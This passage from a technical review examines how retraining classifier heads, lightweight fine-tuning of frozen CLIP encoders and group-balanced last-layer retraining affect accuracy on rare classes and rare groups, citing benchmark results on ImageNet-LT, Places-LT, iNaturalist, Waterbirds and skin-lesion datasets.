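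Kang and colleagues also tried retraining the encoder and head together in the second stage, using class-balanced sampling. This gave 46.3% accuracy overall on ImageNet-LT and 24.5% on rare classes, worse than retraining the head alone. Much of the overall gap was due to the learning rate. With a rate one tenth as large, training both reached 48.8% overall, only 0.7 points behind, but accuracy on rare classes was 22.8%, about four points lower than with a frozen encoder.

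Kang and colleagues used a validation set to choose τ for their weight normalisation figures. On ImageNet-LT, choosing it from the training images instead worked just as well. On Places-LT, doing so gave τ = 0.6 instead of 0.8 and reduced rare-class accuracy from 31.8% to 25.3%. Learning τ by class-balanced training reduced it to 22.7%, lower than with ordinary classifier retraining. A team with fifteen ocelot pictures has few to spare for validation, so it should probably expect results nearer the lower figures.

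### What the comparison leaves open

In these benchmarks, only the class frequencies differ between training and test, so the result is evidence about prior shift but not about changes such as a new camera site or new slang in harmful messages.

The encoders also learned from the same long-tailed images as the heads, so they weren't general-purpose. Places-LT is a partial exception, because its encoder was first trained on all of ImageNet and then on the skewed scenes. In the other benchmarks, the old head was biased because it had trained on skewed data along with the encoder, and a team that uses CLIP has no such head to replace.

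The new heads had fewer than 20 images for each rare class, so the remaining error on those classes also does not measure how much information the features lack. Some of the gap between 27.0% and 61.5% on ImageNet-LT may be estimation noise that more labels would remove.

Kang and colleagues also tried heads with two or three layers, which can draw curved boundaries. Rare-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT fell from 26.8% with a linear head to 24.5% with two layers and 23.7% with three. They take this as a sign that the features already separate the classes well enough for a linear head. Overfitting could equally explain the drop, since a larger head has more parameters to fit to the same few images.

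Their most surprising conclusion was that imbalance might not be a problem for learning good features. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about classifier heads. They trained all their ImageNet-LT encoders on the same skewed collection, and resampling only repeats the few pictures of a rare class without adding new ones. They found that resampling didn't improve the features, which leaves open how much the features would improve with more varied pictures of the rare classes.

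The paper's own results suggest that the encoder matters a good deal. On iNaturalist, training the network for 200 passes instead of 90 raised the original head's accuracy from 61.7% to 65.8%, slightly above the 65.2% from retraining the head on the 90-pass encoder.

### Better encoders hidden by the old head, and overconfident new ones

A poor head can also hide an improvement in the encoder. Zhong and colleagues trained encoders with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. With the original head, a ResNet-50 scored 45.7% on ImageNet-LT without mixup and 45.5% with it. After classifier retraining, the scores were 50.3% and 51.7%. Nam and colleagues averaged an encoder's weights over the later part of training. With the original head, averaging made little difference to overall accuracy on iNaturalist and lowered accuracy on rare classes. With retrained heads, the averaged encoder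 was more accurate than the unaveraged one in every frequency group. Comparing encoders by the accuracy of their original heads on long-tailed data may therefore lead to choosing the wrong one.

Zhong and colleagues mainly studied calibration. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error. For the plain ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT, the gap was 13.7 percentage points. Retraining the head cut it to 9.0, and using mixup in the first stage cut it further to 5.6. The new head was still overconfident, and that error would remain if its predictions were later corrected for class frequencies.

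Their method, MiSLAS, combines mixup with a change to the training targets called label-aware smoothing. Instead of asking for a probability of 1 on the correct class, it asks for 1 − ε, with a larger ε for frequent classes, where overconfidence is worst. The loss then has a finite minimum. With K classes, the best gap between the correct score and each of the others is

log [ (K − 1)(1 − ε) / ε ]

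or about 9.1 for 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1.

MiSLAS also updates part of the encoder. The encoder's batch-normalisation layers rescale features using a stored mean and variance. These come from ordinary sampling in the first stage and don't match the class-balanced data in the second, so Zhong and colleagues recompute them while leaving the learned weights unchanged.

*Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more extreme form of smoothing called Label Over-Smooth. An earlier version by Lu, Sun and colleagues (2024), which calls the method LORT, gives the details. With 100 classes, the training target is about 3% for the correct class and just under 1% for every other. The loss is then lowest when the correct class scores only about 1.1 higher than the others. Lu and colleagues argue that rare classes have noisier scores and that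 keeping all the scores small limits the harm from this noise. The method doesn't require the number of images in each class.

They tested different heads on a single frozen encoder, using CIFAR-100-LT, a set of small photographs in 100 classes of very uneven size. The plain head scored 48.4% overall. Subtracting log-frequency offsets, as in logit adjustment, gave 52.5%, weight normalisation gave 53.0%, and their own method gave 54.9%. Each of the first two corrections gave most of the improvement without any retraining. They report the best of five runs, so a lead of a point or two over the other methods deserves some caution.

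### Retraining after a loss that already allows for class frequency

Kang and colleagues started from encoders trained with an ordinary loss. A developer can instead train the encoder with the logit-adjusted loss, which many papers call Balanced Softmax. Training a new head should then help less.

Lu and colleagues found that retraining the classifier on CIFAR-100-LT helped less when the encoder had been trained with Balanced Softmax. Their best retraining method raised accuracy from 41.6% to 45.2% with an ordinary encoder, but only from 45.9% to 47.1% with a Balanced Softmax encoder. The ordinary encoder with a retrained classifier was still less accurate than the Balanced Softmax network with its original classifier. *Towards Calibrated Model for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition from Prior Perspective* (2021) reports a similar pattern with other methods. In the hardest of three CIFAR-100-LT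 settings, the second stage of MiSLAS added 6.7 points, but the same kind of smoothing added only 0.7 after a first stage that already corrected for imbalance.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues ran the most direct recent test in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (July 2026). They trained networks with Balanced Softmax, froze the encoders, and continued training the heads on balanced batches, usually 16 classes with 8 images each. This second stage added about 7% to 9% to the training time on the two large datasets.

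| Dataset | Head | Frequent | Medium | Rare | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Balanced Softmax | 63.6 | 51.4 | 38.2 | 51.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | The same, retrained | 54.5 | 48.5 | 45.1 | 49.4 |
| Places-LT | Balanced Softmax | 36.8 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 27.6 |
| Places-LT | The same, retrained | 26.2 | 30.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 |

Rare-class accuracy rose in all three runs of each of the eight combinations of dataset and imbalance tested. Overall accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-100-LT, rose somewhat on CIFAR-10-LT and Places-LT, and fell by 1.6 points on ImageNet-LT. The rare-class figures aren't comparable with Kang and colleagues', which cover classes with fewer than 20 images. Here "rare" seems to mean the rarest third of classes, because overall accuracy in the table is almost exactly the average of the three groups' accuracies.

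It is less clear whether the new heads are better or just predict rare classes more often. The second stage balances the batches but keeps the loss's offsets for the original, skewed frequencies. By the formula in the previous section, either correction would be enough on its own. With both, a fully trained head would favour the smallest ImageNet-LT class over the largest by an extra log 256, or about 5.5. A head that starts from the old one and trains briefly may acquire only part of this bias. The Places-LT result fits this explanation, since the retrained head is less accurate on frequent classes than on rare ones.

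A larger offset on the old head's scores might therefore have produced much of the same trade-off without any training. Terven and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test other losses in the second stage. Until someone tests them, the result supports retraining as a low-compute way to trade accuracy on frequent classes for accuracy on rare ones, but it is weaker evidence that the boundaries themselves improved.

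They also tried to compensate for the shortage of rare-class images by generating synthetic feature vectors near the boundary between each image's class and its strongest competitor. On CIFAR-100-LT, this reduced rare-class accuracy from 25.1% to 20.7%. They suggest that a rare class's strongest competitor is usually a frequent class, so the synthetic vectors landed close to the frequent class and moved the rare class's row of classifier weights in the wrong direction.

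### Rare classes that overlap in the features

Giving different encoders the same kind of new head allows a rough comparison of their features. In Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-100-LT experiments, an encoder trained in the ordinary way reached 45.2% with their retraining method, while one trained with limits on the size of its weights reached 54.9%. This 9.7-point difference is larger than the gain from retraining the head on either encoder (3.6 points on the first and 6.5 on the second).

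In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning*, Lin and Yuan (2025) argue more directly that rare classes can be poorly separated in the features themselves. They examined encoders from three earlier contrastive learning methods designed for long-tailed data. Contrastive learning pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. On CIFAR-10-LT, linear probes on the encoders' frozen features were 43.5 to 52.7 points less accurate on rare classes than on frequent ones. Lin and Yuan also plotted one method's features in two dimensions, and the medium-frequency and rare classes overlapped even in the training images.

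Their explanation is that pairs of images from frequent classes dominate contrastive training. They changed the training so that it also pulls each image towards a few others with the same label, using the same number for every class. Linear probes on the new features scored 69.4% on frequent classes and 67.6% on rare ones. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that imbalance does not harm features, and it fits the theory of minority collapse, in which the features of rare classes merge.

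This evidence doesn't show how much of the original gap was due to the features. If the probes were trained on the skewed data without balancing, they would have had the same bias as the original heads in Kang and colleagues' experiments, and class-balanced retraining might have closed part of the gap. Two-dimensional plots can also make classes that are separate in the full feature space appear to overlap. The improvement from changing only the encoder is better evidence, because the new features gave a much more even result under the same kind of probe.

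The complete method of Lin and Yuan scored 32.4% on the rare classes of ImageNet-LT and 75.7% on those of iNaturalist. Its second stage fine-tunes the encoder on balanced subsets of the data, choosing images that the model tends to get wrong. The scores therefore reflect both better features from the first stage and further changes to the encoder and head in the second.

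## Benchmark experiments with broadly pre-trained image encoders

Kang and colleagues didn't use general-purpose encoders, so their results don't show how well a new head recognises rare classes on the frozen features of a broadly trained encoder such as CLIP, or whether changing the encoder would work better.

### How CLIP classifies from text

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and its training gave matching images and captions similar vectors. To use it without labelled pictures, a developer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of an ocelot". The text encoder turns the phrase for class k into a vector t_k, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector z. The prediction is the class with the highest cosine similarity:

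score for class k = (t_k · z) / (‖t_k‖ ‖z‖)

Researchers call this zero-shot classification. It amounts to a linear head without offsets, whose rows are the text vectors scaled to length 1. (The length of z affects every class equally, so it doesn't change the prediction.)

For LIFT (lightweight fine-tuning), Shi and colleagues started their heads from these rows. They kept the cosine form, which prevented frequent classes from gaining the advantage that longer rows had given them in Kang and colleagues' original heads. They multiplied the cosines by 25 because numbers between −1 and 1 are too close together to give confident probabilities among 1,000 classes. They trained with the logit-adjusted loss.

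### A trained head, full fine-tuning and small changes to the encoder

The table gives accuracies from the LIFT paper for a version of CLIP whose image encoder has about 86 million weights. Every prediction is averaged over five crops of the test image.

| Method | ImageNet-LT: frequent | rare | all | Places-LT: frequent | rare | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 45.9 | 40.2 |
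| Head on frozen CLIP | 77.6 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 49.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2 | 53.8 | 74.4 | 51.6 | 36.2 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning randomly chosen weights | 80.9 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 51.9 |
| LIFT with its best added module | 81.3 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 52.2 |

Training a head improved on zero-shot CLIP mainly for classes with many labelled images. On ImageNet-LT, it added 8.4 points on the frequent classes but only 0.3 on the rare ones. On Places-LT, it added 10.8 and 2.3 points, respectively.

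Full fine-tuning did better than the head on frequent classes, but on rare classes it did 14 points worse on ImageNet-LT and 12 points worse on Places-LT. Without the averaging over crops, the head was slightly ahead overall, at 73.5% against 72.9% on ImageNet-LT and 48.5% against 46.4% on Places-LT. Shi and colleagues reran the comparison for LIFT+, their 2025 extension, and got 73.6% against 71.6% on ImageNet-LT and 48.4% against 46.6% on Places-LT. The head's overall lead on ImageNet-LT is fragile, since it disappears in the table, but full fine-tuning does much worse on rare classes in both papers.

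Kumar and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this harm, because full fine-tuning here started from the text vectors, and only the class frequencies differed between training and test.

Lightweight fine-tuning did better than both. In the simplest version, Shi and colleagues trained only a small, randomly chosen share of the weights in each matrix. Training between 0.1% and 2% of the weights worked well, and accuracy tended to fall as the share grew, even with the learning rate tuned each time. The best version, AdaptFormer, keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small side path to each of the encoder's 12 blocks. On ImageNet-LT, the side path compresses a vector of 768 numbers to 32, sets negative values to zero, expands the result back to 768 and adds a scaled copy to the block's output. Together, the side paths contain about 620,000 weights, or 0.7% of the encoder's size.

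This also takes little training. Training took ten passes through ImageNet-LT for LIFT and five for LIFT+, compared with 100 in Kang and colleagues' two stages. These counts exclude the training of CLIP itself, which others had already done.

### How much of the rare-class accuracy comes from the text

On rare ImageNet-LT classes, the head scored 68%, but zero-shot CLIP scored almost the same with no labelled images. Because the head also started from zero-shot CLIP's text vectors, its score doesn't show that fewer than 20 labelled images are enough when the features are good. These figures are for frozen encoders, without averaging over crops. The two papers also report experiments in which the head did not start from the text vectors.

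| Loss | Starting rows | ImageNet-LT: frequent | rare | Places-LT: frequent | rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | random | 82.6 | 13.8 | 53.6 | 7.5 |
| Logit-adjusted | random | 77.1 | 41.2 | 49.4 | 25.0 |
| Logit-adjusted | text vectors | 76.6 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |

The first row shows that a broadly trained encoder doesn't protect against imbalance in the head's own training data. With the ordinary loss, the new head classified only 13.8% of rare-class images correctly, and correcting for class frequency tripled that accuracy. Starting the head from the text vectors added another 26 points on ImageNet-LT and 22 on Places-LT. The rows come from code versions with somewhat different training settings, but the accuracy gaps are too large for that to matter much.

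In these experiments, the class names contributed more to rare-class accuracy than the labelled images did. An encoder with no text side can't provide a starting point from class names, so for such encoders Shi and colleagues set each row of the classifier to the average feature vector of the class's training images. They also tried this on CLIP, together with lightweight fine-tuning. Rare-class accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 63.2% from a random start, 69.4% from class averages and 73.4% from text. Text descriptions without the class name gave 68.2%, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the name itself.

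The short training runs probably put random initialization at a disadvantage. Even when initialized from text vectors, the head on frozen features reached only 61.6% on rare classes at the learning rate that suited LIFT, compared with 67.2% at its own best rate. A head trained for longer might depend less on being initialized from the class names.

### Possible reasons for the loss on rare classes

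To explain why full fine-tuning hurts rare classes, Shi and colleagues took two measurements of the features. The first was the cosine similarity between the average vectors of different classes, which was high in frozen CLIP and close to zero after full fine-tuning. The second was the similarity between individual images and their class average. For rare classes, these similarities had nearly the same spread in training and test images with frozen CLIP, but the spreads no longer matched after full fine-tuning. Lightweight fine-tuning separated the class averages about as well as full fine-tuning and kept the spreads matched.

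They conclude from the first measurement that the frozen features limit accuracy on frequent classes because the classes are too similar. High similarity alone doesn't show this, because the vectors may all share a large common component. For example, two class averages at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but a linear head can separate them using only the second coordinate. The better accuracy after lightweight fine-tuning is stronger evidence that the frozen features left room for improvement.

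The second measurement is more convincing because frozen CLIP serves as a control. With only a few images per class, each training image pulls the average towards itself, so it looks closer to the average than a new image would. This would also happen with frozen features, yet their two spreads nearly matched. The mismatch therefore appears to come from fine-tuning, as the density-ratio argument requires.

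A mismatch between training and test images may not be the whole explanation, because it can't account for errors on the training images. At its best learning rate, the fully fine-tuned network correctly classified only 72.8% of its rare-class training images from ImageNet-LT, compared with 91.7% for the head on frozen features. At LIFT's higher learning rate, full fine-tuning got 86.0% of them right, but its accuracy on rare-class test images fell from 52.1% to 43.4%.

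In *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025) argue that lightweight fine-tuning doesn't remove the problem either. They feed a text description of each class into the image encoder's attention layers during fine-tuning, and find that this helps rare classes less than frequent ones. They attribute the gap to the limited variety in the rare classes' few training images, which would also limit a classifier on frozen features.

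### Telling species apart

ImageNet-LT and Places-LT mostly contain everyday objects and scenes, which web captions often describe. iNaturalist 2018 is a harder test of general-purpose features because its classes are species, many of which differ only in small details. Zero-shot CLIP is good at naming an organism's kingdom or phylum but poor at naming its species. Even a version with a larger image encoder reached only 5.8% accuracy at the species level.

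That failure is weak evidence about the image features, because it could come from the text side: Shi and colleagues point out that CLIP may not recognise uncommon class names. A trained head is a better test of the features, and it reached 57.9% on the smaller encoder. The frozen features therefore held far more information about species than the text prompts could extract.

They still fell well short of what the task needed, as these results for the smaller encoder show.

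| Method | Frequent species | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on frozen CLIP | 46.7 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 57.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 70.3 | 73.1 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| LIFT | 72.4 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.1 |

On iNaturalist, full fine-tuning beat the head by 14.8 points overall and 10.6 on rare species, the reverse of the result on the other two benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues' theory roughly predicts this, since its guarantee for the frozen encoder holds only if the pretrained features are already good. iNaturalist also has 437,500 training images, about four times as many as ImageNet-LT, so full fine-tuning had more data to learn from.

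CLIP's broad training didn't make up for the missing detail. Kang and colleagues got 65.2% by retraining the classifier on a smaller network trained only on iNaturalist. Shi and colleagues list an earlier result of 76.1% for a network with the same design as CLIP's image encoder, trained without CLIP's weights.

For the frequent species, the head was limited mainly by what it could extract from the frozen features, rather than by a lack of labels. Each of these species has more than 100 training images, but the head classified only 53.7% of those images and 46.7% of new ones correctly. Training and test accuracy usually converge as labels are added, so more images would probably have left this head near 50%. The loss is designed to hold back frequent classes, which lowers both figures, but LIFT used the same loss and reached 88.0% on the training images and 72.4% on new ones.

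It's less clear that the encoder had discarded the detail altogether. Shi and colleagues also ran LIFT on iNaturalist with smaller added modules (about 1.2 million weights, or 1.4% of the encoder's size), and CLIP still reached 77.7%. If such a small addition is enough, the earlier layers probably already responded to most of the relevant details, and the final vector either dropped them or kept them in a form that a linear head couldn't use. Nobody in these experiments tried a nonlinear head on the frozen output, which could have helped to show which of these happened.

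The choice of encoder and the image size also affect accuracy. With lightweight fine-tuning, an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger labelled version of ImageNet, did slightly better than CLIP on iNaturalist (81.9% against 80.4%) but worse on Places-LT (49.2% against 52.2%). Increasing the image width from 224 to 336 pixels raised LIFT's accuracy on species from 84.4% to 87.0% with the larger CLIP encoder. Shrinking a picture can blur together fine details, such as an ocelot's spots, so that the encoder can't use them.

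### Blood cells, skin and chest X-rays

Medical images are further from CLIP's training data than animal photos are. In *SciLT*, Chen and Su (2026) tested CLIP with lightweight fine-tuning on microscope images of blood cells, photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays, and compared it with ResNet-18, a small network, trained from scratch on each dataset. They use "domain shift" to mean the distance between CLIP's training data and the medical task. They split each dataset at random, so the training and test images come from the same source.

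With the logit-adjusted loss, CLIP raised balanced accuracy from 95.8% to 98.2% on blood cells and from 65.9% to 72.4% on skin lesions. It lowered balanced accuracy from 24.6% to 20.8% on chest X-rays, where a modest-sized network without broad pre-training did better. Chen and Su adapted CLIP and didn't test a head on a fully frozen encoder, so these results don't show how well the original features would have done.

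They also tested whether the last layer gives the best features. They attached a second head to the layer before it and trained both heads with the same loss. On chest X-rays, the earlier layer gave 14.2% on rare diseases, compared with 11.3% for the last layer. They suggest that rare classes depend more on the original pretrained features because there are too few images of them to learn good new features.

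The gain on rare diseases came with a loss on the middle group, from 35.6% to 32.4%, and balanced accuracy fell from 20.8% to 20.2%. Balanced accuracy was also lower with the earlier layer on the other two datasets, including by 3.6 points on skin lesions. Chen and Su leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future work, and a difference of three points in one small group could be due to chance. They also measured a distance between the feature distributions of the two layers, which shows that the layers differ but not that the last layer has lost something useful.

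The paper's own method, SciLT, blends the features of both layers and combines two heads, one trained with the logit-adjusted loss and the other with the ordinary loss. On chest X-rays it raised ordinary accuracy from 19.7% to 36.3%, but its accuracy on rare diseases was 6.1%, about half that of plain LIFT. Plain LIFT would therefore be a better choice for a hospital searching for rare diseases, although its accuracy on them is also poor.

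### Adding synthetic rare-class vectors

A developer who keeps the encoder frozen can still try to compensate for the shortage of rare images by generating additional feature vectors. In *Efficient Long-Tail Learning in Latent Space by sampling Synthetic Data* (2025), Sharma did this with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, and generated the vectors around the features of each class's own images. Terven and colleagues had earlier generated vectors near the boundary with a competing class, which lowered accuracy on rare classes.

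The method first scales every feature vector to length 1. For each image, it finds the most similar image of the same class and uses the distance between the two to set how widely it scatters new vectors around the first image's vector. If the pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, for example, the new vectors have an average similarity of about 0.95 to the vector they surround. It draws new vectors until every class is as large as the largest one, then fits an ordinary linear head to the real and synthetic vectors together.

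On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 100, accuracy was 84.1% without any balancing and 89.0% with the synthetic vectors. Two other methods achieved most of that gain. Repeating the real vectors of rare classes gave 87.3%, and SMOTE, an older method that places new points between neighbouring examples, gave 88.7%. Sharma didn't test the logit-adjusted loss on the same features, so it remains possible that a frequency correction would have done as well.

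Sharma also reports a 7.3-point lead over LIFT+ on this benchmark, but with a larger encoder. With an OpenCLIP encoder the same size as LIFT+'s, Sharma's method scored 83.5%, while LIFT+ scored 81.7%, or 83.4% with averaging over crops. With SigLIP, another large general-purpose encoder, Sharma's method scored 84.0%, five points lower than with the large OpenCLIP encoder. That difference is as large as the gain from adding the synthetic vectors.

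On Places-LT, Sharma's frozen encoder scored 48.3% overall and 47.0% on rare classes. LIFT, with an equally large encoder, scored 53.4% overall and 53.3% on rare classes. Sharma suspects that the features limit accuracy because the encoder condenses the whole picture into one vector, which makes similar kinds of scene overlap, but the experiments don't test this directly.

The result qualifies the earlier finding about text, because Sharma got 47.0% on rare scenes without using class names, about the same as the text-based head on the smaller encoder. With a stronger encoder, balanced data and a fully fitted head, a developer apparently doesn't need class names on this benchmark. But the synthetic vectors stay close to the real images, so they can't supply a view of the ocelot that is missing from the fifteen pictures.

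### Rare in the labels or rare in pre-training

In all these experiments, "rare" means rare in the labelled benchmark. CLIP's training data may include thousands of pictures of a class that has only five images in ImageNet-LT. ImageNet-LT was made by removing images from ImageNet, so there is no reason to expect its rare classes to be rare on the web.

Zero-shot accuracy gives an indirect check, since it doesn't use the benchmark's labelled images. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT was almost equal for frequent and rare classes, at 69.2% and 67.7%, and on Places-LT it was higher for rare ones. By this measure, the rare classes in these two benchmarks were not especially difficult for CLIP. Its high accuracy on them shows that broad pre-training can make up for a shortage of labels, but is little evidence that it can do so for concepts that were also scarce in the pre-training data.

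iNaturalist is closer to that second situation, because its imbalance is natural. A species that few people photograph for iNaturalist probably has few pictures elsewhere on the web. Zero-shot accuracy with the larger encoder was 11.1% on frequent species and 4.9% on rare ones, which fits that idea. Names could explain it just as well, since rarely photographed species tend to have rarely used names. The trained head points the other way, with 62.1% on rare species and 46.7% on frequent ones, though the loss favours rare classes and the groups may differ in difficulty.

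None of these benchmark experiments tests this directly, which would mean counting the pictures of each class in the encoder's pre-training data and comparing that count with the accuracy of a head trained on equal numbers of labelled images per class. For the wildlife agency, it is mildly reassuring that ocelots are rare in its labels but not on the web. A class that is new to the world, such as a recently coined code word in harmful messages, may be rare both in the labels and on the web, and the results on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT don't apply to it.

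## Experiments on rare groups and misleading correlations

A class can have plenty of training examples and still contain a rare group. In Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this problem, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Each picture shows a bird cut from one photo collection and pasted onto a background from another. About 95% of the training waterbirds appear over water, and about 95% of the landbirds appear over land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird over land. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training set but wrong on all 56 of these pictures.

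Researchers call a link like this a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. The wildlife agency would have the same problem if most of its ocelot pictures came from one camera with a fallen log in view, since the head could learn to recognise the log.

### Retraining the head on equal groups

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested a remedy called Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It resembles class-balanced retraining, but it balances groups, such as "waterbird over land", instead of whole classes:

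1. Train the encoder and head in the ordinary way on the skewed data, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and throw away the head.
3. Take a small held-out set with group labels, keep every example of its smallest group, and draw equally many at random from each other group.
4. Fit a new linear head to the features of these examples, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

They repeat the last two steps ten times and average the weights. On Waterbirds, the new head learns from about 500 pictures with 2,048 features each, so the penalty matters. Removing it lowers worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%.

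Three other datasets have similar shortcuts. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic online comments. About 58% of the toxic training comments mention a demographic identity such as a religion, compared with 38% of the non-toxic ones, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity.

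| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These results are close to those of Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group and needs a group label for every training example. Group DRO scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the four datasets.

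The lower average accuracy matters most for CivilComments, where about 89% of the training comments are harmless. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points, so unless the new head also found fewer toxic comments, it wrongly flagged at least 5 more of every 100 harmless ones. These extra false positives would greatly reduce precision where toxic comments are much rarer than in this dataset.

The old head on Waterbirds did not use all the information that the encoder provided. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% without retraining. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94.0% even for a network trained on no waterbirds over land and no landbirds over water.

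### Fine-tuned and general-purpose encoders

The image encoders in the table above were all pre-trained on ImageNet, and the text encoders on books and Wikipedia. Kirichenko and colleagues then fine-tuned each one on the skewed task data before freezing it. The main DFR results therefore don't show how well a new head works on general-purpose features.

They also ran smaller comparisons on the two image datasets, including one with an encoder trained only on ImageNet. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

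| Encoder training | What they trained on the balanced held-out set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the task | New head | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| The task only | New head | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | New head | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet only | Whole network | 89.3 | 84.4 |

On Waterbirds, a new head on the general-purpose encoder did almost as well as fine-tuning the whole network on the same balanced data, so the frozen features contained nearly everything that fine-tuning could extract from those pictures. On CelebA, fine-tuning the whole network did 11 points better than a new head. The ImageNet features either lacked some of the information about hair colour or held it in a form that a linear head couldn't learn to use from so few examples.

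### Why held-out examples work better

DFR can also take its balanced set from the data that trained the encoder, but this gives lower worst-group accuracy.

| Examples used for the new head | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Reused training examples | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Training examples, with the rare groups withheld from the encoder | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

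Kirichenko and colleagues explain the gap by the encoder adapting to the 56 waterbirds over land in its training set, so that a head fitted to the features of those birds does worse on new waterbirds over land. Shi and colleagues proposed the same kind of mismatch for rare classes after full fine-tuning.

To test the explanation, the experiment in the last row again trained the head on training examples, but used an encoder that had not been trained on the rare groups among them. This recovered all of the loss on CelebA and much of it on CivilComments, but none on Waterbirds. The Waterbirds gap may be partly due to the amount of data, since four groups of 56 make only 224 pictures, compared with about 500 in the balanced held-out set. More data can't explain the gap on CivilComments, where the held-out set is only about a sixth the size of the training set.

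Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common groups separately for the encoder's training data and the head's. Retraining the head clearly improved on ordinary training only when the head's data were better balanced than the encoder's. When both were equally imbalanced, retraining on data the encoder had not seen brought no significant gain. The researchers had suspected that each class's training features collapse towards a single point while held-out features stay spread out, but they found no such collapse within the usual length of training.

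A frozen CLIP encoder avoids the mismatch from reused examples, so the wildlife agency can train the head on all its labelled pictures except those it needs for choosing settings and testing. The agency still has to balance the groups.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

Better worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the new head ignores the misleading feature. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions had coloured patches stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created the missing group by adding patches to 60 malignant pictures for validation and 479 for testing.

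| Group | Accuracy before DFR | Accuracy after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues then examined what the new head relied on and found that 96% of its weights were zero. Activation maps, which show the parts of a picture that contribute most to a prediction, highlighted the lesion more than before but still highlighted the patch in some pictures. They also mapped individual features. Some responded only to patches, and the new head had dropped them. Others responded to the lesion when there was no patch, but to the patch when there was one, and the head kept some of these. A linear head can't separate the two responses of such a feature, although it could in principle offset the patch's effect with another feature.

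The maps are weak evidence on their own, because Le and colleagues show only a few examples and acknowledge that the maps may be inaccurate. The retrained head was also 13 points more accurate on malignant lesions with a patch than on those without, which is another reason to doubt that it ignores patches. This gap may be because the malignant lesions had artificially added patches, while the benign ones had real patches. The retraining data had the same difference, so the head could have learned it as a new shortcut.

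Much of the improvement may also have little to do with patches. Before retraining, the network detected about 65% of malignant lesions, whether or not they had a patch. The training set had 1,914 malignant images and 14,445 benign ones, and DFR raised accuracy on the rarer class while lowering it on the common one. Moving the decision boundary to correct for class frequency would have the same effect.

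Kirichenko and colleagues found a shortcut that a new head could only partly remove. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture more than by shape. On pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its head on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, but training a whole network on those pictures raised it to 81%.

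### Large gaps on frozen CLIP features

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 general-purpose models on nine benchmarks without fine-tuning the encoders. They report gaps of up to 80.7 points between average and worst-group accuracy for zero-shot classification. The largest gap was for a CLIP model on Living-17, a dataset of broad animal classes whose groups are narrower kinds, such as gibbons and gorillas within "ape". The model classified 86.7% of pictures correctly overall but only 6.0% in the worst group.

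The table gives worst-group accuracy for the same CLIP model on four of the benchmarks. CIFAR-10.02 combines pictures of the same classes from two collections, and its groups differ by source.

| Classifier on frozen CLIP features | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
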